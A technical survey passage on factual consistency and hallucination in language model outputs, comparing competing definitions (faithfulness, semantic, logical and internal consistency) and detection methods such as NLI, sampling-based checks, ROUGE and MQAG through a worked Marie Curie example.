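# Factual consistency in language model outputs: definitions, black-box detection and fact-checking

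## What a factual consistency check compares

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. The result usually reads well whether or not it is true. Factual consistency usually means agreement between this output and something it should match, such as a document the user supplied or known facts about the world. Researchers call a failure to agree hallucination, although they define both terms in competing ways. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a shared test bed for 16 hallucination detectors, identify healthcare, law and finance as fields where such errors can have serious consequences.

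A factual consistency check starts with an output and the claims in it, where a claim is one statement that can be true or false on its own. A person or a program compares each claim with a reference and decides whether the reference supports it, contradicts it, or does neither. A rule then combines these verdicts into one label or score for the whole output. The same text can pass or fail if any of these parts changes. For that reason, *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers build hallucination tests, treats hallucination as a property of the input, output, evidence and unit of evaluation together, not of the model alone.

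### Marie Curie's Nobel Prize

Suppose the source document contains only the sentence "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics." A model asked about her several times produces three claims.

| Claim | Relation to the source | True in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Supported | Yes |
| Curie moved to Paris in 1891 | Neither | Yes |
| Curie's shared physics prize dates from 1908 | Contradicted | No |

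An output is faithful when the source supports every claim in it, even if the source is wrong. It is factually correct when it contains no false claim about the world. The Paris claim is true, but the source does not support it, so an output that includes it can be factually correct without being faithful.

A source can also support a false claim. If a misprint in the source dates the prize to 1904 and the model copies that year, the claim is consistent with the source but false. A model that wrote the correct year, 1903, would contradict the source.

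Belikova and Rykov allow for three kinds of evidence: a text supplied with the task, passages retrieved by a search, and world knowledge as of a given date. A check can also compare an output with other outputs of the same model, as Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) do in *SelfCheckGPT* to look for errors.

### From sentences to claims and back to one label

Most sentences contain more than one claim, so many checks begin by splitting them. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's 1905 publication of special relativity and his 1921 Nobel Prize. Splitting the sentence at "and" leaves a second half that begins with "He" and can't be verified on its own, so a repair step replaces "He" with Einstein's name. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also requires each claim to follow from the original sentence, because a careless split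 can add information that the sentence didn't contain.

Automatically splitting responses into claims seems to work well enough on encyclopedia-like text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and another 13 needed surrounding context to make sense. The sample was small, and the people checking it had built the method. Manakul and colleagues label whole sentences instead, though they acknowledge that one sentence can mix true and false information.

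Checks also differ in the verdicts they allow. *Distill and Align Decomposition* uses only two, supported and not supported, so the true Paris claim gets the same verdict as the false 1908 claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) but counts only the first as support, so the final result is again a split between supported and not supported. A similar choice arises when the reference is world knowledge and no one can verify a statement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, count all such statements as hallucinations to keep the standard clear, but note that others would not count those that agree with common sense.

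The rule for combining verdicts into a final result can matter as much as the verdicts themselves. Take the output "Marie Curie, who moved to Paris in 1891, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics", and check it against the original one-sentence source. The output fails if every claim needs support, but passes if only a contradiction counts against it. If the score is the share of supported claims, the output gets 50%, because one of its two claims is supported. But a splitter could also break the prize claim into four (that Curie won a Nobel Prize, that it was in physics, that it was the 1903 prize, and that she shared it), which would raise the score to four out of five, or 80%. Belikova and Rykov warn that claim-level results are not interchangeable across splitting policies, even when the verification step is similar.

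Li and colleagues avoid the problem by judging each response as a whole. They use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and then they drop the abstentions. This makes very different tasks comparable but doesn't show where in a response the error lies.

### Natural language inference

Programs often assign the relation by natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In a consistency check, the reference is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The Curie source entails the repeated claim, is neutral towards the Paris claim and contradicts the 1908 claim.

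An NLI model assigns probabilities to entailment, neutral and contradiction. For the Paris claim, these might be 0.04, 0.85 and 0.11. A checker that flags claims with a low probability of entailment would flag this one, but a checker that flags only claims with a high probability of contradiction would not. Neither result shows whether Curie moved to Paris, because NLI tests only whether a claim follows from the premise. Given the misprinted source, a perfect NLI model would label the 1904 claim as entailed.

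### How a model samples an answer

Checks that use the model's own answers as the reference depend on the way it produces them. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out how the scores become probabilities. Divide each score z by a number T, the temperature, take the exponential, and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

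p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the text so far is "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in", each year is a single token, and only four years are possible next tokens. Invented scores give the following probabilities.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 4 | 97.9% | 83.1% | 57.9% |
| 1911 | 2 | 1.8% | 11.2% | 21.3% |
| 1904 | 1 | 0.2% | 4.1% | 12.9% |
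| 1908 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 7.8% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here 1903. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so 1908 sometimes appears. The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.83 make an answer with probability 0.60. In this literature, a sample is one complete answer generated by sampling.

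According to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a temperature near 0 puts almost all the probability on the top token, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and a higher temperature flattens it. In the invented example, 20 samples would contain three or four wrong years on average at temperature 1 and about eight at temperature 2, even though the model's scores are the same. Disagreement between samples therefore depends partly on the temperature setting. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) object in *Consistency in Language Models* that sampling at high temperature can force out tokens the model would normally avoid, which exaggerates its inconsistency. The other approach they describe is to reword the question without changing its meaning.

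*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising the temperature can lower the entropy, or overall spread, of a language model's complete outputs. This can happen because systems apply temperature to one token at a time. A higher setting may make the model more likely to choose a first token after which the rest of the text is nearly fixed, and the loss of variety later can outweigh the gain at the start.

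Manakul and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the answer they wanted to check and to 1 for the 20 samples they compared it with. Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same text every time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its programming reference that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

### What a detector can use

Li and colleagues sort methods for finding hallucinations by how much of this process they need access to. A black-box method uses only the text that the model returns. In the Curie example, that text is "1903" and, if the question is repeated, perhaps an occasional "1911". A grey-box method also uses token probabilities, such as the 83.1% assigned to "1903". A white-box method uses internal states, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its scores, so the person running the check needs access to the model's internals.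 In Li and colleagues' tests, the best performance rose with more access, but more access did not reliably improve results.

Users of commercial models often cannot set the temperature or obtain token log probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a page of its programming reference, offers a temperature between 0 and 2 and the log probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position, though support varies by model. For OpenAI's newer models, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off, which is not possible with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave temperature out, and Claude Opus 4.7 already returned an error for non-default temperatures.

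Grey-box methods that need token probabilities can't be used on GPT-6 Astra, and black-box methods are harder to control. Anyone can still ask the model the same question 20 times, but nobody outside the company can repeat the procedure of sampling one answer at temperature 0 and 20 at temperature 1.

### Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a check works, researchers need labels to compare it with, and they usually want to know first whether two people would give the same labels. Raw agreement flatters the labellers, because some of it would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

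κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 claims as supported or unsupported. Both call the same 60 supported and the same 20 unsupported. They disagree on the other 20, and each calls 10 of those supported. They therefore agree on 80% of the claims, and each has called 70 supported. If they labeled at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

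Now suppose that both people call 78 claims supported and 2 unsupported, and their 20 disagreements again split evenly. Raw agreement is still 80%. But each person has now called 88 claims supported, so chance agreement rises to 79% and kappa falls to 0.05. Raw agreement is high almost entirely because both people usually answer "supported".

Manakul and colleagues report a kappa of 0.595 for 201 sentences that two people labelled as accurate, minor inaccurate or major inaccurate. Kappa rose to 0.748 when the researchers merged the two inaccurate labels, so some of the disagreement was over how bad an error was. Kappa measures only agreement, so it also rises when both people make the same mistake.

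### AUROC and AUC-PR

Most detectors score each item and leave the user to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. Two measures assess how well the scores rank the items without fixing a threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct item. Suppose a detector gives two false claims scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three true claims scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The false claim at 0.9 ranks above all three true claims, and the one at 0.5 ranks above only one. The false claim therefore ranks higher in four of the six possible true-false pairs, giving an AUROC of 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

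AUC-PR is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the detector flags. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each error. In the example, the first error is in first place (precision 1/1) and the second is in fourth (precision 2/4), so the average is 0.75. The chance level is the share of positives (the items the detector is supposed to find), which here is two out of five, or 0.40.

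AUROC and AUC-PR can differ sharply when errors are rare. If the detector is given ten times as many true claims, with the same spread of scores, the AUROC stays at 0.67. But the second error now ranks below 20 true claims, so a user checking the flagged claims has to read through 20 false alarms to reach it. Precision at that point is 2/22, and the AUC-PR falls to 0.55, against a chance level of 0.06.

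Published AUC-PR figures are also easy to misread without the chance level. In the data of Manakul and colleagues, 1,392 of 1,908 sentences contained an inaccuracy, so guessing scores 72.96 out of 100 at finding non-factual sentences and 27.04 at finding factual ones. A grey-box baseline, the average token probability from GPT-3, scored 83.21 and 53.97 respectively. Both scores are a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect, although the first is much higher.

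AUROC avoids that problem, and Li and colleagues use it as their main measure, with hallucinations as the positive class. But no measure corrects for a difference in the unit of evaluation. Belikova and Rykov scored a single detector prediction against character, word, entity and sentence annotations, using a different metric for each, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

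## How factual consistency and informational consistency are defined

Papers on consistency differ in what they count as an error, so a detector's score means little unless the reader knows which definition its developers used. Novikova and colleagues reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers write a definition to fit their own study, some use a very broad one, and some leave the term undefined. The results sometimes contradict each other.

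### Belief and principle

In *BECEL*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) tried to fit the competing definitions into one scheme. They started from behavioural consistency, which in psychology means acting on the same principles. They define a language model as consistent if it can "make a coherent decision not contradictory to its belief". The belief is whatever the model treats as true, and the principle is the property that determines which decisions are coherent. Different choices of belief and principle give three types of consistency: semantic, logical and factual.

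Semantic consistency means making the same decision on texts that have the same meaning. For example, a semantically consistent model gives the same year whether it is asked in what year Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics or when she became a joint winner of that prize.

Logical consistency means making decisions that don't contradict each other logically. Jang and colleagues list four kinds:

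- Negational: p is true if and only if not-p is false. A model that accepts "Curie shared the 1903 prize" must reject "Curie did not share the 1903 prize".
- Symmetric: f(x, y) = f(y, x). If the task is to judge whether two sentences about Curie mean the same, their order should not matter.
- Transitive: if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z. If the source implies that Curie won a physics prize, and winning a physics prize implies winning a prize, a model that accepts both steps must also accept that the source implies she won a prize.
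- Additive: if f(x) = f(y) = c, then f(x + y) = c. A classifier that files each of two sentences about Curie under "science" should file them under "science" when they are joined.

Each kind applies only to tasks where its logical property holds. For example, a sentence about a footballer's new contract is still about sport when negated, so there is no negational test for topic classification.

Neither semantic nor logical consistency requires a true answer, and accuracy doesn't guarantee either. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with ten examples whose correct labels are all "true". A model labels eight correctly. After the order of the texts is swapped, it again labels eight correctly but misses a different two. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but its label changes for four of the ten examples.

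A single model can also do well on one type of consistency and poorly on another. Jang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to classify whether two sentences are equivalent. Rewording one of the sentences changed the model's prediction only 8.4% of the time. Reversing a sentence's meaning should have changed the prediction, but it stayed the same 84.2% of the time.

### Common facts and given context

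For factual consistency, Jang and colleagues treat the model's output as the belief and factual correctness as the principle. They define a model as factually consistent if its outputs are "not contradictory to the common facts and given context".

Factual consistency does not fit neatly under their general definition. Semantic and logical consistency compare a model's decisions with one another, but factual consistency compares an output with something outside the model. A model that always dates Curie's physics prize to 1908 instead of 1903 never contradicts itself, so it meets the general definition but not the factual one.

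The requirement is also weak, because an output only has to avoid contradicting the source. The Paris claim therefore passes even though nothing in the source supports it, while the 1908 claim fails.

The larger difficulty is that the definition requires an output to be consistent with both the common facts and the given context, which can conflict. If the source has the 1904 misprint, an output that gives 1904 contradicts the common facts, and one that gives 1903 contradicts the given context. No output that dates the prize can meet the definition, which has no rule for which reference takes precedence.

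Anyone who reports a factual consistency score has to choose a reference, but Jang and colleagues may not have needed a rule for choosing one. The research they cite on factual consistency covers summarization, question answering and dialogue, where the task often suggests which reference is meant. They also left factual consistency out of their benchmark, saying others had already studied it well, so they never had to apply the definition to a hard case.

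### Faithfulness, and intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Summarization researchers usually judge consistency against the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span (a run of words) that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document don't count as hallucinations. Under this definition, the Paris and 1908 claims are hallucinations, but the misprinted 1904 is not, because the summary copies it from the document.

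Maynez and colleagues then divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. In one of their examples, a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival, and a system's summary refers to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in it confirms that he had held the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

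Later researchers often define the two types differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe the now standard distinction, in which intrinsic hallucinations directly contradict the source and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it. The 1908 claim is intrinsic under this definition because it contradicts the source, but it seems to be extrinsic under the older one because the year does not appear in the source, just as "Nigel" does not appear in the BBC article. The Khan example changes from intrinsic to extrinsic, because an article that fails to confirm that he was mayor does not contradict it. Counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

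Neither version depends on whether a claim is true. Maynez and colleagues use the term "factual hallucination" for correct information that is missing from the document. The Paris claim is one, and so is the year "2016" in a summary of the mayoral article, a detail that the human-written summary also included. They argue that such additions are acceptable if they make a better summary, just as a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, but they acknowledge that the field had no consensus on this.

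The tolerance would have made little difference in their data, since more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. A checker that treated every addition as false would usually have been right for those systems, but it would work badly on a model whose additions are mostly true.

Two other uses of these words can mislead. Novikova and colleagues describe factual inconsistency in summarization as new information that contradicts the source, so the Paris claim would not count. They also discuss work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which a "faithful" explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, regardless of any source document.

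### The same fact under every wording

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, define consistency without an outside reference. They gave models such as BERT, which predict a missing word, pairs of prompts like "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A model is consistent if its answers to such near-paraphrases do not contradict each other, so answering NBC to one and ABC to the other is inconsistent.

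The definition works only for relations in which each subject has one right answer. Albania and Bulgaria both border Greece, so a model that names one and then the other has made no mistake, and Elazar and colleagues leave such relations out. A loosely worded prompt can easily have more than one right answer too. "Curie won a Nobel Prize in" can be completed with 1903, for physics, or 1911, for chemistry, while the only correct completion of "Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in" is 1903.

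Answers can also differ without conflict. Elazar and colleagues note that a model may predict a city as someone's birthplace under one wording and its country under another without contradicting itself, so Warsaw and Poland would be compatible answers for Curie. Their test is stricter and requires the same entity every time.

A model's score is the share of pairs of wordings whose answers agree. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose four wordings of the Curie question get the answers 1903, 1903, 1903 and 1908. Three of the six pairs agree, so the score is 50%, even though three of the four answers are right. If all four wordings get the wrong answer, 1908, the score is 100%.

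Elazar and colleagues state that consistency does not require correct answers, and they measure accuracy separately. One of their baselines always predicts the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject, so it is perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate. BERT-large was less consistent, at 61.1%, but more accurate, at 48.1%. It gave the right answer under every wording only 29.5% of the time. Consistency and accuracy were still related, since BERT-large was more consistent on facts for which at least one wording produced the correct answer.

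Jang and colleagues call this semantic consistency. The names are easy to confuse because Elazar and colleagues say they study whether models are consistent "with respect to factual knowledge". In their introduction, they also list a summary that agrees with its original document as an example of consistency, though this involves no rewording.

### How "information consistency" changed its reference

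The term "informational consistency" is recent and appears mostly in two papers by Manakul, Liusie and Gales. In the earlier one, *MQAG* (2023), they used "information consistency" to mean agreement between a summary and its source. They noted that the meaning of consistent information depends on interpretation, and they adopted Maynez and colleagues' concept of faithfulness. They excluded "factuality", which would also accept valid facts from outside the source.

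They also gave a formula for the opposite, information inconsistency, which is the expected distance between a question-answering model's answers from the source and its answers from the summary. For example, the model might be asked when Curie moved to Paris and given four years to choose from. If the summary says she moved there in 1891, the model should choose 1891 from the summary, but the one-sentence source gives it no reason to prefer any of the four. The distance should therefore be large, and the claim counts against the summary even though it is true.

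In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul and colleagues applied the term instead to multiple responses from one model. They proposed to measure "information consistency between the different responses" and then listed five ways of measuring "informational consistency", apparently meaning the same thing. One of the five is MQAG, with other samples replacing the source document.

Manakul and colleagues do not define the term in this second paper, and they use it for more than one kind of comparison: between samples from one model, between a document and its summary, and between a model's response and the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article.

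The five scores can't serve as a definition either, because they don't all measure the same relation. One is based on the probability that a sample contradicts a sentence, while another comes from asking a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. If none of 20 samples about Curie mentions Paris, for example, they neither support nor contradict the Paris claim.

The paper's gloss on "factual" is loose as well. It covers statements "grounded in valid information", without saying which information is valid.

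Novikova and colleagues are therefore right that *SelfCheckGPT* uses informational consistency without defining it. However, they describe "informational and/or factual consistency" as part of the taxonomy in *BECEL*, which has no informational category. The closest category in *BECEL* would be semantic consistency, since repeating a question is the simplest way to ask something with the same meaning.

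The mistake matters because it classifies agreement between samples as factual consistency, which implies that agreement is a kind of accuracy. *SelfCheckGPT* was meant to test whether such agreement indicates accuracy.

A summary that departs from its source has failed if it was meant to be faithful, but an output that departs from another sample may still be correct. For example, if the output dates the prize to 1903 and a sample dates it to 1908, the two are inconsistent even though the output is correct.

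### A formal definition for repeated answers

Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, supply something close to the missing definition, under the name internal consistency. A model M and a question x give a distribution of possible answers, O(M, x). Repeating the question, or rewording it, draws a set of answers from that distribution:

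Y = {y₁, y₂, …, yₙ}

The less the answers in Y vary, the more consistent the model is on that question. The definition allows both repeating and rewording the question, so it covers the comparison in *SelfCheckGPT* and the one made by Elazar and colleagues. Liang and colleagues extend the definition to a model's internal states and to the tokens it chooses under different decoding methods.

They offer two simple measures of consistency, both negative so that more variation gives a lower score. One is the negative variance of the answers. The other is the negative entropy, −H(Y), where p(y) is the share of the samples that give answer y:

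H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The choice between variance and entropy affects which disagreements count as serious. Suppose four samples date Curie's physics prize to 1903 and a fifth dates it to 1904. The variance is 0.16 and the entropy is 0.72. If the fifth answer is 1911 instead, the variance rises to 10.24 but the entropy stays at 0.72. Variance depends on how far apart the answers are, so it treats 1904 as almost consistent with 1903, while entropy depends only on which answers match. Liang and colleagues warn that both measures work only for tasks whose answers are numerical labels, so free text needs another way to decide whether two answers agree.

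One of their own experiments shows how far this property can be from truth. They asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, how many full stops are in the string ".!..!..!" and sampled five answers: 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The string has five full stops, so the only correct answer was the one that was inconsistent with the rest.

### Two criteria for the same reference answer

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the difference between faithfulness and factual correctness into two formulas. They are concerned with question-answering datasets, which pair each question with one or more short reference answers. Let a be the model's answer, c a claim in it, and R the set of reference answers. R ⊨ c means that the reference provides enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts it. A label of 1 marks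 a hallucination:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is verifiable and not true, and 0 otherwise

"Verifiable" here means specific, like a date, a name or a number. For example, the question "In what year did Marie Curie share the Nobel Prize in Physics?" has the reference answer "1903".

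| Model's answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 0 | 0 |
| 1903, and she had moved to Paris in 1891 | 1 | 0 |
| 1903, and she had moved to Paris in 1895 | 1 | 1 |
| 1908 | 1 | 1 |

The criteria differ only on the second answer, which adds a true detail to a correct year. Short reference answers make this case likely, because almost anything a model adds will be missing from them. Both criteria apply to the whole answer, so the third answer fails both because of its wrong detail, even though its year is correct.

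Valjakka and colleagues object to benchmarks that are meant to measure factual correctness but base their labels on faithfulness. They do not argue that y_fact is always the better criterion. Faithfulness may be what the tester wants in summarization, or when a model answers from retrieved documents.

Even y_fact does not fully capture factual correctness, because it can miss vague false claims. For example, "Curie's work attracted little interest" is false, but it may not count as verifiable because it isn't a date, name or number, and it does not contradict the reference answer "1903".

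A mistake in the reference causes more trouble. If the dataset wrongly gives the year as 1904 instead of 1903, the answer "1903" gets a label of 1 because it contradicts the reference, even though it is true. Read literally, the formula also gives "1904" a label of 1, because that year is false. As in the *BECEL* definition, an answer must satisfy two references, and here no year satisfies both.

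Valjakka and colleagues avoid this problem in practice because they use "true" to mean judged correct under their annotation procedure. Annotators look at the reference first and consult outside sources only if it doesn't settle the claim, so they would probably accept "1904" and reject "1903", even though "1903" is correct.

### Reference world, view and conflict policy

Liu and colleagues propose a definition that makes the tester state which reference wins. It has several parts:

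- The reference world, W, is whatever the tester treats as the truth. Formally it consists of possible states of the world, possible interaction histories (such as instructions and dialogue), and rules about which combinations are admissible.
- The view function, V, selects the part of W that is relevant to the input and that the model is supposed to have access to.
- The conflict policy, P, determines what happens when sources disagree.
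- The truth function, T, labels each claim as true, false or unknown, given W and P.

For an input x, an output y hallucinates if and only if it contains at least one claim c such that:

T(x, c) = false

In the Curie example, W is the one-sentence source and P is the policy that the source overrides outside knowledge. The 1903 claim is true and the 1908 claim is false. If the source contains the misprint, the 1904 claim becomes true and the 1903 claim false. If P is instead that real-world facts override the source, those two verdicts are reversed. Either policy settles the conflict that *BECEL* leaves open, and the definition does not favour one over the other.

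The view has less effect on the verdict. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the model answers Haruki Murakami. The model's view is empty because it has no documents to consult, but the claim is still false according to the official records. The view is more useful for understanding what a remedy does. For instance, retrieving documents changes what the model can see but not what is true.

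Liu and colleagues also reserve the word hallucination for wrong claims about W. An agent hallucinates if it tries to click a "Submit" button that is not on the page, but it makes a planning error if it reads the page correctly and chooses a bad action.

The definition's weak point is that it does not count claims of unknown truth as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no real capital. The model's output names a capital, which is false, and gives a population of two million, which they label unknown. The output counts as a hallucination because of the capital. If it had given only the population, it would not have counted as one, even though the model had no basis for the number.

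This also makes it harder to accept that the definition unifies the older ones. If the source is W, the Paris claim seems to be unknown and therefore not a hallucination, but Maynez and colleagues would count it as one because the source doesn't support it. To match their definition, the tester would have to add a rule that anything missing from the source is false.

Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption in their summarization example, where the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". But they don't explain how much a complete description covers. A complete account of the 1903 prize might still omit when Curie moved to Paris. In the 2026 revision of the paper, they acknowledge that unknown claims may need separate rules and that benchmark designers still have to choose how to split an output into claims.

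The revision also acknowledges that no complete W exists for questions about the world. A tester has to use a limited reference from a particular date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, so the test measures agreement with that snapshot. The claim that Curie won two Nobel Prizes would be false or unknown when checked against an encyclopedia from 1910, but one from 1912 could support it.

The table applies each definition to the original Curie source, without the misprint. Where a definition uses the model's other answers as the reference, the verdict depends on those answers.

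| Definition | Reference | Relation required | Shared the 1903 prize | Moved to Paris in 1891 | Prize dates from 1908 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency (Jang and colleagues) | Common facts and the given context | No contradiction with either | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Faithfulness (Maynez and colleagues), also the stated meaning of information consistency in *MQAG* | Source document | Support | Pass | Fail | Fail |
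| Consistency under rewording (Elazar and colleagues) | Answers to reworded questions | No contradiction between answers | Pass if the other answers agree | Pass if the other answers agree | Pass if the other answers agree |
| Informational consistency in *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul and colleagues) | Usually other samples from the same model | Not defined; five different scores | Depends on the samples | Depends on the samples | Depends on the samples |
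| Internal consistency (Liang and colleagues) | The whole set of sampled answers | Little variation | No verdict on a single claim | No verdict on a single claim | No verdict on a single claim |
| y_faith (Valjakka and colleagues) | Reference answers | Support | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| y_fact (Valjakka and colleagues) | Reference answers, then outside sources | No contradiction and no false specific claim | Pass | Pass | Fail |
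| Hallucination with the source as W (Liu and colleagues) | Source document | No false claim | Pass | Pass as unknown, unless the source counts as complete | Fail |
| Hallucination with real-world facts as W (Liu and colleagues) | Real-world facts | No false claim | Pass | Pass | Fail |

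## Comparing an output with a source text

A test of faithfulness needs a comparison method, which scores or labels an output against its source. The simplest methods match words. Others test whether the output follows from the source, compare a model's answers to the same questions about each text, or ask a language model to judge whether the output is faithful.

### Word overlap and embedding similarity

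ROUGE counts the words, or short runs of words, that two texts share. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Precision is the share of the output's words that also appear in the source, and recall is the share of the source's words that also appear in the output. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

A word-overlap score is high for copied text and drops only slightly when one word is wrong. For example, if the source is "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics", an output that changes only the year, to 1908, shares eight of its nine words with the source and scores 0.89. The accurate paraphrase "Curie was a joint winner of the physics prize in 1903" scores 0.60.

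ROUGE normally compares a summary with one that a person wrote. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, point out that a summary can match the human one well and still add details that the source lacks. Comparing the summary with its source instead creates a different problem, because the two texts differ so much in length. In one dataset that Manakul and colleagues used to test *MQAG*, the average source has 442 words and the average summary about 20. At those lengths, a summary made up entirely of words from the source would score only about 0.09.

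BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token from its context. The precision version finds the most similar source token for each output token and averages the similarities. "Joint winner" can now score well because it resembles "shared". But 1903 and 1908 are likely to have similar embeddings too, so the wrong year may still lower the score only slightly.

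Comparing words in context, as BERTScore does, helps when two texts use the same words in different roles. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 methods, includes a pair of sentences about music tracks. In one, Tommy Lee produces and Michael Beinhorn plays drums, and in the other their roles are swapped. On a dataset of such pairs, word overlap had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing, while BERTScore reached 0.78.

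### Entailment between source and output

An NLI check uses the probability that the source entails the output as the score. Early attempts had low accuracy. In one cited in *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), standard NLI models were right about 52% of the time when classifying summaries as consistent or inconsistent. *SummaC* attributes this to the models having been trained on pairs of single sentences, which left them unable to handle long documents.

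Their solution is to split both texts into sentences and run the NLI model on every pair. In their example, a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary give 12 entailment probabilities. The method keeps the highest one for each summary sentence, which is the best support that the document offers:

0.98, 0.99, 0.04

Only the third sentence is unsupported. The average of the three scores is 0.67. When the same NLI model processed the whole document and summary at once, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91 and missed the error.

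A single extreme score can distort a maximum, so a second version of the method is trained to use the whole distribution of scores for each sentence. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, about five percentage points above earlier methods. Balanced accuracy averages the share of consistent outputs that a checker accepts and the share of inconsistent outputs that it flags, so a checker that accepts everything gets 50%, no matter how rare errors are.

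Checking sentence pairs can miss support that is spread over several source sentences. If the source is "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. The award came in 1903", neither sentence alone entails that she shared the 1903 prize. Larger models reduce the need to split the source. In *TRUE*, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters read the whole source and did as well as the sentence-pair method, although both did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens.

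Small NLI models remain in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied one to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, with the full trial record as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis. It reported both the mean probability of entailment and the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5. These two measures can differ widely. If every sentence scores 0.55, the mean is 0.55 but the share is 100%.

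### Asking both texts the same questions

Question-answering checks assume that a faithful output and its source give the same answers to the same questions. A model picks a span from the output, such as "1908", and writes a question whose answer is that span. A second model looks for the answer in the source. A program then compares the two answers and combines the results over all the questions. QAGS, an early method of this kind, compares the wording of the answers, so "the Sorbonne" and "the University of Paris" may count as different.

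Manakul and colleagues avoid comparing wordings by making the questions multiple choice. MQAG works in four steps:

1. One model reads the output and writes a question with its answer.
2. A second model adds three wrong options.
3. A third model answers the question twice, once from the source and once from the output, and gives a probability for each option both times.
4. A formula measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The score is one minus the average distance over all the questions.

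For the distance they chose total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ Σ |p(option given source) − p(option given output)|

Suppose an output dates Curie's physics prize to 1908, and the question asks for the year.

| Option | Probability given the source | Probability given the output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1908 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
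| 1911 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1898 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

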